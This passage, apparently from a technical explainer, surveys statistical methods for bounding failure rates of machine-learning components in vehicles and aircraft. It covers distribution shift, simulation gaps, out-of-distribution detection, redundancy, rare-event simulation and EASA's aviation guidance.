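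A manufacturer can limit the shift by restricting where and when the machine may operate. For example, the machine could switch a function off in fog, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise fog.

### Reweighting the samples

If engineers know how the frequencies have changed, they can make the old data resemble the new conditions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, do this with an *importance weight* for each sample, which is the probability of its input in deployment divided by its probability in the data. The method has three steps:

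1. Find the weight w of each calibration sample, and an upper limit B on all the weights.
2. Keep each sample with probability w/B and discard the rest.
3. Count the failures among the samples that remain, and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound.

The remaining samples follow the deployment distribution, so the usual argument applies. On average, N/B samples remain. If fog rises from 1% to 10% of encounters, a foggy encounter has a weight of 10 and a clear one a weight of 0.91. The maker keeps all the foggy encounters and 9.1% of the clear ones, which reduces about 138,000 encounters to 13,800.

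If there are no misses, this gives about the same bound as multiplying by B. Reweighting helps when misses occur in conditions that have become rarer. Suppose the 138,000 encounters include 20 misses, all in clear weather. About two would remain after the discarding, giving a bound of about 0.0014 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the ordinary bound by B would give 0.0036.

Engineers have to estimate the weights. Park and colleagues train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, sort the images into ten bins by its output, and compute a confidence interval for the weight in each bin. They then assume the worst case, giving the highest plausible weight to each calibration sample that the prediction set gets wrong and the lowest to each one it gets right. The method uses half of δ for these intervals and assumes that the distributions vary smoothly within each bin.

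Their experiments used image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The calibration data were 50,000 images in six styles, and deployment used one style only. The target was an error of at most 10%, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Deployment images | Method | Sets missing the true label | Average labels per set, out of 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | Ignore the shift | 14.2% | 13 |
| Sketches | Calibrate for ε/B | 2.0% | 142 |
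| Sketches | Reweight, allowing for errors in the weights | 7.8% | 40 |
| Infographics | Ignore the shift | 36.3% | 36 |
| Infographics | Calibrate for ε/B | 0% | 345 |
| Infographics | Reweight, allowing for errors in the weights | 7.8% | 216 |

Reweighting met the target in both cases, but a correct guarantee cannot make up for a component that performs badly in the new conditions. For infographics, the classifier's top guess was wrong for 71% of the images, so the sets contained well over half of all the labels.

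### Bounds for every nearby distribution

Engineers who don't know the new distribution can widen a margin until it holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. If that distance is a total variation of η, they calibrate for a miss rate of ε − η instead of ε. For the cyclist predictor with 99 calibration encounters, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.03, they use the 98th smallest error as the margin instead of the 95th. If η is 0.05 or more, no finite margin is valid. If they know instead that each prediction error can grow by at most r, they add r to the margin.

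Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tested this approach on a simulated vehicle sharing a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. A margin wide enough for all conditions would be very conservative, so they first adapt the calibration data to current conditions. The vehicle measures how fast the other agents are moving sideways, and a generative model produces 500 to 1,000 artificial prediction errors typical of that speed. The planner then adds an allowance for the difference between the artificial and real errors.

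The experiment used ten environments with progressively larger shifts, five for training the generative model and five for testing. With fixed calibration data, the vehicle often violated its safety limit if it planned only once, at the start. Artificial data without the extra allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments and safety was almost perfect. Continual replanning prevented many collisions even when the margins had failed, so a low collision rate alone does not show that the margins are valid.

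The theorem requires r to be at least as large as the true distance, and Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions, or from runs in similar conditions if they have none. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. Even with a correct r, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. Each planning step took less than half a second, but the simulated controller acts every eighth of a second.

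*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) extends PAC-Bayes bounds in a similar way, for linear systems. It measures the shift by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old disturbances would have to move to match the new ones. If moving a disturbance by one unit changes the cost by at most L, a shift of r raises the average cost by at most Lr. L depends on the controller, so training can favour controllers less sensitive to disturbances.

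### From simulation to reality

Bounds from simulated tests apply to the real machine only if simulation and reality match. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the mismatch as many separate gaps, each from a physical effect that the simulator reproduces badly. Some gaps matter much more than others. *RobustRLlib* (2026) varied eight factors for a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest change measured, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur.

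Dolgov's spacecraft experiment measured how such a gap affects a guarantee. The networks were trained on synthetic images, then tested on both synthetic images and real images of a physical model of the spacecraft under two kinds of lamp. The distances in the real images matched those in the synthetic ones, so any extra difficulty came from appearance. On synthetic test images, the regions contained the true value in 88% to 91% of cases. On real images, the most accurate networks' regions contained the true orientation in only 9% to 15% of cases under a lamp that imitated direct sunlight, and in 21% to 38% under diffuse light.

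The probability of one event therefore fell by about 0.75 or more in sunlight, so η was at least that large. To restore 90% coverage there, one type of network would have needed to allow for errors of up to about 160 degrees instead of 29, and 78% of all orientations lie within 160 degrees of any given estimate. Adjusting the network with unlabelled real images lowered its errors but raised coverage only to between 11% and 20%. Dolgov considers reweighting unpromising here because the synthetic and real images barely overlap.

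A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draw real environments at random and recreate each one in simulation. They run the policy in all the simulations and in a random subset of the real environments. The estimate is

real success rate ≈ simulated success rate + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

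In a hypothetical example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulations. In 100 trials, each run in both simulation and reality, it succeeds 88 and 80 times respectively. Subtracting this gap of 8 percentage points from 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%. A confidence interval around this estimate is valid however bad the simulator is, but its width depends on how closely the simulated and real outcomes agree. If they differ in only eight of the paired trials, the difference varies less than the real outcome does, so the interval is narrower than one from the real trials alone. If the outcomes are unrelated, the interval is wider than it would be without the simulations.

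In experiments with robot manipulation policies, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials for similar bounds. The method saves much less when failures are rare. Every real failure either also happens in simulation or is a mismatch, meaning that the simulator did not reproduce it. Showing that mismatches occur in at most 0.1% of cases at δ = 10⁻⁶ takes 13,809 pairs of real and simulated trials with no mismatch. Testing the robot directly would take as many real trials to show the same bound on failures.

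Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, address an earlier step, the move from the equations used to design a controller to a detailed simulator with random noise. They tested a controller for a small wheeled robot, designed with an older method that ignored this noise, and 44 of 1,000 simulator runs ended in a collision. Their own method runs the simulator many times from a grid of states and fits a function that bounds the gap between the next state given by the equations and the simulator's average next state. The controller design then treats this gap as a disturbance.

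The proof bounds the sampling error at one state and input at a time, so a guarantee for the whole grid would need a union bound. The method also assumes that the simulator is close to reality, so the guarantee does not cover the transfer from the simulator to the physical robot.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An alternative to bounding a shift is to try to recognise unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, inputs and hand control to a backup. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, divided the input space into boxes according to the density of training data. They imagined points spread evenly over the space and used a decision tree to separate regions with plenty of real data from nearly empty ones. The system rejects inputs from boxes with a low score.

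Their motivating example used the same model of wall-following robot as Boursinos and Koutsoukos. A classifier was almost 100% accurate on its training samples but 66% accurate on test samples that the training data did not represent, and it remained very confident far from that data. Across their experiments, models made more errors on average in low-scoring boxes, but the score does not bound the failure probability.

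In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran set out to bound the probability that a detector accepts an unfamiliar image. They trained a generative model on 1,600 images from a driving simulator, all from one stretch of road in bright, dry weather. They then drew 100,000 samples from the model's learned distribution, and the detector rejected 4,359 of them. From this count, they calculated a bound of 4.6% at δ = 10⁻⁶.

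But the samples came from the distribution the model had learned as familiar, so each rejection was a false alarm. The paper calls sampling from the unfamiliar distribution infeasible. A detector that accepted every image would get the lowest possible bound, although it would miss every unfamiliar input. The result is useful as an estimate of false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 4.4% would mean more than one false alarm a second.

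*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims a guaranteed detection rate for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its networks learn to reconstruct the machine's next state from its current one, and a large reconstruction error suggests the environment has changed. The method sets the alarm threshold using only runs in the training environment.

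With one network and δ = 0.05, the published algorithm raises the alarm unless the error is below the 5th percentile of the calibration errors. It therefore flags about 95% of familiar transitions, and at least 95% of unfamiliar ones if these are no more likely than familiar ones to produce such a small error. An alarm that went off at random 95% of the time would match that detection rate without the assumption. The experiments used five networks and raised the alarm only when all five errors exceeded their thresholds. This reduces false alarms, but the argument then supports a detection rate of only 75%.

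The detector's measured performance is better evidence than its guarantee. In four simulated control tasks with changes such as altered gravity, its overall AUC was between 0.76 and 0.88, and it beat the four other detectors in the comparison on every task. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar case a higher score than a random familiar one, and guessing gives 0.5. At 0.76, the detector still scores the familiar case higher in about a quarter of such pairs.

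Data from familiar conditions cannot bound how often a detector misses unfamiliar inputs. Any detector that doesn't reject everything accepts some region of the input space, and a new kind of input could fall entirely inside that region. Engineers can collect examples of a particular unfamiliar condition, such as heavy rain, and bound the detector's miss rate for that condition. They can also test the detector and the component together and bound how often the component errs without the detector flagging the input. Both bounds apply only to the conditions tested.

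Monitoring many encounters can reveal a shift that a detector misses in a single encounter. If a new kind of vehicle makes up 1% of encounters, a car meets one about every 25 hours, and the change may soon show up in a fleet's records. The maker can then update the system, but the first car to meet such a vehicle has to avoid it without the update.

### Attackers choose their inputs

None of these guarantees cover adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a component fail, because they are not random draws from the sampled distribution. An attacker who can recreate an encounter that the detector misses can cause a failure every time. If all encounters came from the 0.1% that the detector misses, η would be 0.999 and B would be at least 1,000, so both formulas would give a bound of 1. Many attacks also use patterns that almost never occur naturally, so no useful B exists for them.

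Engineers can obtain a bound for one fixed attack by treating it as another distribution shift. Park and colleagues tested an attack that makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, and a standard classifier mislabelled 99.97% of the altered images. After they adapted the network to unlabelled examples of the attack and reweighted the calibration data, the prediction sets contained an average of 14 of the 1,000 possible labels and missed the true label in 4.9% of cases, within the 10% target. However, the attack was computed against an earlier network, and the bound does not cover an attacker who designs new images against the adapted one.

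## Failure rates too low to show by sampling

Even if deployment matches the data, engineers cannot collect enough trials to confirm the failure rates they set for the worst accidents. The target for the braking detector was one miss in 1,000 encounters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The requirement excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

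Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this low rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

By the zero-failure formula, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes ln(20)/10⁻⁹, or about 3 billion, hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for 342,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 would need about 900 years, far longer than the aircraft would stay in service. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the test would take 13.8 billion hours.

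### Why testing and debugging fall short

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

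Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from its record of failures and repairs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the rate that a flight controller handling ten inputs a second would need, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

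Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each successive bug takes longer to find and fixing it tends to remove a smaller share of the risk. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A team that retrains a detector on its misses can expect similar diminishing returns, because the common kinds of miss show up first.

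Systems that act rarely are an exception, because they can be tested much faster than they run in use. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years for the same target. A flight controller or a car makes many decisions a second, so its tests can't be sped up as much.

A Bayesian calculation doesn't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

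t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This equals one half when t = t₀. An observer can therefore give the system an even chance of running another billion hours without failure only after watching it run for a billion hours without failure.

Strong prior beliefs can replace the missing test hours, but then the test contributes almost nothing. In the simplest version of their model, an observer who initially expects a median time to failure of b hours expects b + t₀ after t₀ hours without a failure. To expect a median of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, the observer must therefore have expected 999,000 before the test.

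### Miles driven by automated cars

Human drivers kill people far more often than airliners fail catastrophically, but fatal crashes are still too rare for a test fleet to measure their rate in a practical amount of time. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

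Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its published figures imply about three such crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. Given three crashes, the true rate is below about 0.029 per million miles at 95% confidence, roughly a seventh of the human rate. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

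The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. If none of the crashes was fatal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. The benchmark is also a national average for all roads, while Waymo's data come from a few cities. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data. Waymo notes that none of these cities gets much snow.

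The 271.3 million miles were also driven on several software releases. Waymo approves each release separately, using a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence), and later checks that process against the crash record. The record is good evidence that the process has produced safe cars so far, but a zero-failure bound for the newest release could count only the miles driven with that release.

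Some developers want a stricter target than matching human drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate at about 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per hour and argues that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. It estimates that showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes 30 billion miles, or a billion hours at 30 miles per hour. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without a fatal accident, so 95% confidence takes 90 billion miles without one. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that pace, 90 billion miles would take about 450 years.

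### Redundant sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose combining several moderately reliable sensing systems. They first define which sensing errors matter, and borrow Valiant's term for it. Let Q(s, a) score how good action a is when the true situation is s. A sensing system is PAC in their sense if

P(score of the action chosen from sensor data ≥ score of the best action − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

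Here ε is a tolerance on driving quality and δ is a failure probability. The definition does not separately account for the confidence that comes from a finite sample.

Under this definition, whether a measurement is acceptable depends on the decision it leads to. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead but places it 5 metres too far to one side. The error is only about 3% of the distance, but it can make the vehicle appear to be on the roadside instead of in the car's lane, so the car doesn't brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly counts a sensing failure as relevant to safety only if it would prevent the car from following its safety rules.

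For dangerous errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use three subsystems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger. It therefore misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each misses with probability at most p, and any two miss together with probability at most cp², where c = 1 if they fail independently. There are three pairs, so by the union bound

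probability that the car misses the danger ≤ 3cp²

With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each subsystem needs only about 300,000 failure-free trials for 95% confidence in its own bound, or about 410,000 for 95% confidence that all three bounds hold. False alarms, which can be dangerous at high speed, need a separate but similar bound.

This comes to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour if a trial is an encounter and the car has four encounters an hour, but about 10⁻⁶ per hour if a trial is one second of driving.

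The result depends heavily on c. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables all three subsystems, such failures alone occur with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, about 33 times the independent figure. Subsystems can also fail together without any common fault, simply because some encounters are harder than others. Suppose each subsystem misses one in 1,000 of the hardest 1% of encounters and none of the rest. Its overall miss probability is still 10⁻⁵, but the joint failures all fall in that 1%:

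| How the failures of the three subsystems are related | Probability that at least two miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One failure in 1,000 is shared by all three | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Independent within the hardest 1% of encounters, none elsewhere | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One failure in 100 is shared by all three | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because the technologies have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are impaired by bad weather but not by those objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. These differences are good reasons to expect few shared failures from weather, but weaker reasons to expect few from an unusual obstacle that was missing from the training data of all three.

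Experience with conventional software is a reason to be cautious about assuming that separately developed components fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, each written by a separate team, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as programmers had long hoped. Littlewood and Strigini add that using several versions does improve reliability, though by much less than it would if they failed independently.

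Testing can't confirm that the three subsystems fail together as rarely as required. If they share failures at a rate of 10⁻⁸, 300,000 joint trials have a 0.3% chance of revealing one. Showing that the shared rate is below 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion joint trials, as many as testing the whole car would. Redundancy can still make a car much safer, since even a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ is a thousand times lower than a single subsystem's. But tests can support only part of the claimed reduction to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the rest comes from the assumption about c.

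### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Zhao and others, lets them use this knowledge without specifying a full prior distribution. They state only the beliefs they can justify, such as a probability θ that the system never fails. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

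In this case, the worst assumption is that if the system can fail, its failure probability p is just above the permitted ε. That makes an unacceptable system as hard as possible to detect. After N trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(p ≤ ε) ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ᴺ)

Unlike a PAC guarantee, this is a probability that the particular system is acceptable. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, reaching 95% takes:

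| Prior probability that the system never fails | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 billion |
| 50% | 2.9 billion |
| 90% | 750 million |
| 94% | 190 million |
| 95% | none |

A prior of 50% barely reduces the test hours compared with an ordinary test, while a prior of 90% reduces them by about three quarters. For the test to be short enough to be practical, the engineers must be almost as confident before it as they want to be afterward. Few people would claim that a neural network never makes a mistake. If the engineers instead claim that its failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, each nonzero figure in the table rises by about a ninth.

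The method is more useful for modest targets. With θ = 90%, showing that a system matches the human death rate that RAND used would take 69 million miles, which a large fleet can cover in months, instead of 275 million.

A good record with earlier products is one possible source for θ. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who has seen all n earlier projects succeed, and has no other information, should give the next one a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes therefore justify a prior of 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its product met the 10⁻⁹ target, which nobody can observe directly.

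In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), Dong, Huang and colleagues look for prior knowledge inside the learned component. They combine an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with tests of whether small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer. These tests check many inputs around each recorded one, so they can find weaknesses that an ordinary test set misses. But the profile is also an estimate. If it leaves out one encounter in a million, failures in those encounters alone could produce a failure rate a thousand times higher than 10⁻⁹.

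### Simulating rare failures

Three billion hours of driving is more practical in simulation, where ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would finish in about three and a half years. *Importance sampling* aims to shorten this by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road and then correcting for the difference.

In an invented example, a car crashes only when three independent conditions coincide: dense fog, an icy road and a stationary lorry beyond a bend. Each occurs in one run in 1,000, so the crash probability is 10⁻⁹. The engineers instead simulate each condition in half of the runs:

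1. All three coincide in one run in eight, and the car crashes in each of those runs.
2. Each of these runs is more common in the simulation than on the road by a factor of 500³, or 125 million.
3. The engineers therefore count each crash as 1/125,000,000 of a crash.
4. The estimate is 1/8 × 1/125,000,000 = 10⁻⁹.

About 700 runs give this estimate a standard error of 10%. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 billion.

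The altered simulation needs far fewer runs than ordinary simulation because it relies on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the car also crashes in one run in ten million for some unrelated reason, in ordinary weather on a clear road. The 700 runs would almost certainly contain no such crash, and the estimate would still be 10⁻⁹ with a small apparent error, although the true probability is about 100 times higher. A bound that allows for failures anywhere has to cover these ordinary conditions. Only one in eight of the altered runs has them, so showing with 95% confidence that the probability of such crashes is below 10⁻⁹ would take about 24 billion runs, eight times as many as ordinary simulation.

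Adaptive methods start with less knowledge and shift the simulations towards failures as they find them. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied one to a complete driving system in a simulated motorway scenario. The method evaluated the system 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation, which is useful but far smaller than the factor in the invented example.

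*Splitting* methods estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. At each stage, engineers restart many simulations from the runs that have come closest to failure. If one run in ten brings the car within 20 metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those within 15 metres, and so on, nine such stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. This works well when danger builds up gradually, but it helps little if a detector simply fails to recognise an overturned lorry, because earlier runs give no sign that the failure is near. Littlewood and Strigini note that software often fails abruptly like this, on particular combinations of events rather than under rising stress.

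All of these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator. As with the paired trials in the last section, showing that the simulator misses real failures at a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ takes as many real trials as testing the car directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that validating the simulator for one driving policy doesn't validate it for a new one. A simulator might predict one policy's accident rate perfectly, while a new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react the same way, the simulator will miss the resulting accidents.

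Rare-event methods therefore reduce computing time, sometimes greatly, and are good for finding failures that engineers can fix. Evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ still depends on assumptions about the simulator and the coverage of the search.

### A verified backup

Engineers can also give the learned component a looser target. In the *simplex* architecture, the learned controller normally drives, while a monitor checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. The backup takes over before that stops being true. An accident then requires two things to go wrong:

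accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × probability that the protection fails in one

If the learned controller creates a dangerous situation at most once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in at most one such situation in a million, the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. This does not assume that the failures are independent, because the second rate applies specifically to situations that the learned controller creates. Showing the learned controller's rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous situation, a million times fewer than showing the 10⁻⁹ rate directly.

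However, showing that the protection is reliable enough takes about 3 million successes. The situations that test it arise once in 1,000 hours of normal driving, so waiting for 3 million of them would take 3 billion hours. To save driving time, engineers must stage the situations in quick succession or replace the tests with a proof. Staged situations must resemble those that the learned controller actually causes.

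A proof is possible when the backup follows simple rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define safe distances from the physics of braking. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. They also specify how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe, and prove that a car following these rules will not cause a collision, whichever allowed actions its planner chooses. The planner can therefore be a neural network with no statistical guarantee of its own. The proof assumes limits on what other road users will do, such as how hard the car in front can brake, and it doesn't cover collisions that others cause.

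It also assumes that the car senses its surroundings correctly. If the planner and the monitor share a perception system and it misses a stationary lorry, the planner doesn't brake and the monitor doesn't intervene. The accident rate can then be as high as the rate of such misses, so the perception system has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target, and it is usually the hardest learned part to verify. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps only to the extent that the two sensors don't fail at the same time.

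Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the machine, and the real machine may differ from it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers have to plan for verification from the start by limiting the number of interacting parts and making it easy to model how their failures affect each other. The backup also needs a safe state it can reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

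Of the four approaches, this one reduces the need for data the most, provided that the proof holds and the backup doesn't depend on the learned component. The learned component's bound still matters, because the looser it is, the more reliable the protection must be. If the engineers can guarantee at most one dangerous situation in 100 hours, instead of one in 1,000, the protection may fail in at most one in 10 million such situations, and testing it would take 30 million successes instead of 3 million. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using bounds from learning theory in the hazard analysis of the whole system, but they note that such bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude above the measured error.

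## Use in aviation and other safety assurance

An aircraft maker that wants to use a learned component must convince a regulator that the whole aircraft remains safe. A bound on the component's failure probability can support that case. The regulator also needs to know the conditions in which the component will operate, why the data represent them, and how the failure probability fits into the aircraft's hazard analysis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance that covers each of these questions.

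### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and the worse the effect, the lower the probability they have to show. They also assign a development assurance level to the software and hardware involved, which determines how strictly the makers must design, review and test it. For large aeroplanes, the usual figures are:

| Worst effect of the failure | Usual assurance level | Highest average probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours that show this at 95% confidence |
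|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

Engineers do not assign conventional software its own failure probability in these calculations. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), that engineers calculate random failures only for hardware. They treat software errors as design mistakes, and rely on a strict development process and the system's architecture to keep the risk from these mistakes low.

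That approach depends on deriving the software's behaviour from written requirements, step by step. Engineers can't do this for the weights of a neural network, which come from data. EASA therefore allows safety assessments to use a measured error rate, as long as the estimate is conservative. It also acknowledges that relating probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

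### The studies by EASA and Daedalean

EASA prepared its guidance partly through two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. From July 2019 to March 2020, they studied a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to the runway, and from July 2020 to May 2021, they studied one that detects other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the traffic-detection study and summarises the earlier one.

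The landing study adapted the V-shaped process for conventional systems, in which engineers work down from the system's requirements to its parts, and then back up, verifying each level. The adapted process is shaped like a W because it has two rounds of development and verification. In the first, the team prepares the data, trains the network and tests it. In the second, the team converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies the converted version. The test of the trained network provides the performance guarantee for the safety assessment.

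According to EASA, the landing study also found that bounds based on model complexity are often too loose to use for large networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, as with the VC bounds for deep networks.

The traffic-detection study examined what can invalidate a guarantee after training. For example, the aircraft's computer may store the weights with less precision than the training computer did. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the guarantee still hold after this conversion. If the converted network gives a different answer in at most one landing approach in 10,000, a failure bound of 0.001 rises to at most 0.0011. Developers can avoid this increase by running the held-out test on the converted network, provided they did not use the test data to choose the conversion. EASA's concept paper includes such a test as a separate objective.

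Cima and colleagues also warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the team carefully controls for this reuse, for example with a union bound over the models. Another prerequisite, in their view, is checking that inputs in flight match the expected distribution. Both were research studies, and EASA and Daedalean state that their report creates no expectation of future certification.

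### What EASA asks of applicants

Objective LM-04 in the concept paper reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under LM-14, the applicant should also verify those bounds on the test set. Both objectives apply to Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which make decisions or act under a person's supervision.

EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in operation. The bound then has the form

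P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

This ε limits the gap, not the failure probability. For example, a network that fails on 0.04% of its training data and has a gap of at most 0.06 percentage points has a failure probability of at most 0.1%. LM-04 does not prescribe a value for ε or δ.

As an example, EASA gives a bound for N training samples and a class of models with VC dimension d:

G < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

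Even a simple component that checks ten sensor readings against upper limits, with a VC dimension of 10, would need about 188 million samples for a gap of 0.001 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The usual form of the theorem has slightly larger terms, d(ln(2N/d) + 1) and ln(4/δ), which raise the number to about 200 million. An applicant should therefore check the constants before relying on the formula.

EASA doesn't rule out tighter complexity bounds in future. It also suggests compressing the model to reduce its complexity. This simplifies the network itself, whereas Pick-to-Learn compresses the sample. For now, EASA points applicants to bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on complexity, and notes that these require a large test set in addition to the training data. A held-out test with a Clopper-Pearson bound fits this description. In LM-04, EASA thus asks for a PAC-style bound but leaves the method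 open.

Comparing a calculated failure bound with test results under LM-14 adds limited assurance. Suppose an applicant calculates a bound of 0.001 from the training data and then sees no failures in 1,000 test approaches. At δ = 10⁻⁶, that test only shows that the failure probability is at most 0.0137, so it can't confirm the calculated bound. A test set large enough to confirm the bound would establish it without the calculation. The comparison is most useful when the network fails far more often in the test than the bound allows, because one of the assumptions is then probably false, such as the assumption that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

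EASA will initially not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B, because it has little operational experience with its guidance and still lacks ways to show compliance with some objectives at those levels. EASA also excludes components that keep learning in operation, and restricts *unsupervised learning*, in which the training data have no correct answers attached, to level D or its equivalents.

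Excluding levels A and B also keeps the first applications mostly in the range where testing can give meaningful evidence. Running 300,000 failure-free hours is expensive but feasible with many simulators or a large fleet.

### From a bound to a hazard analysis

EASA also describes one way to turn a generalisation bound into safety requirements. In outline, the applicant would:

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
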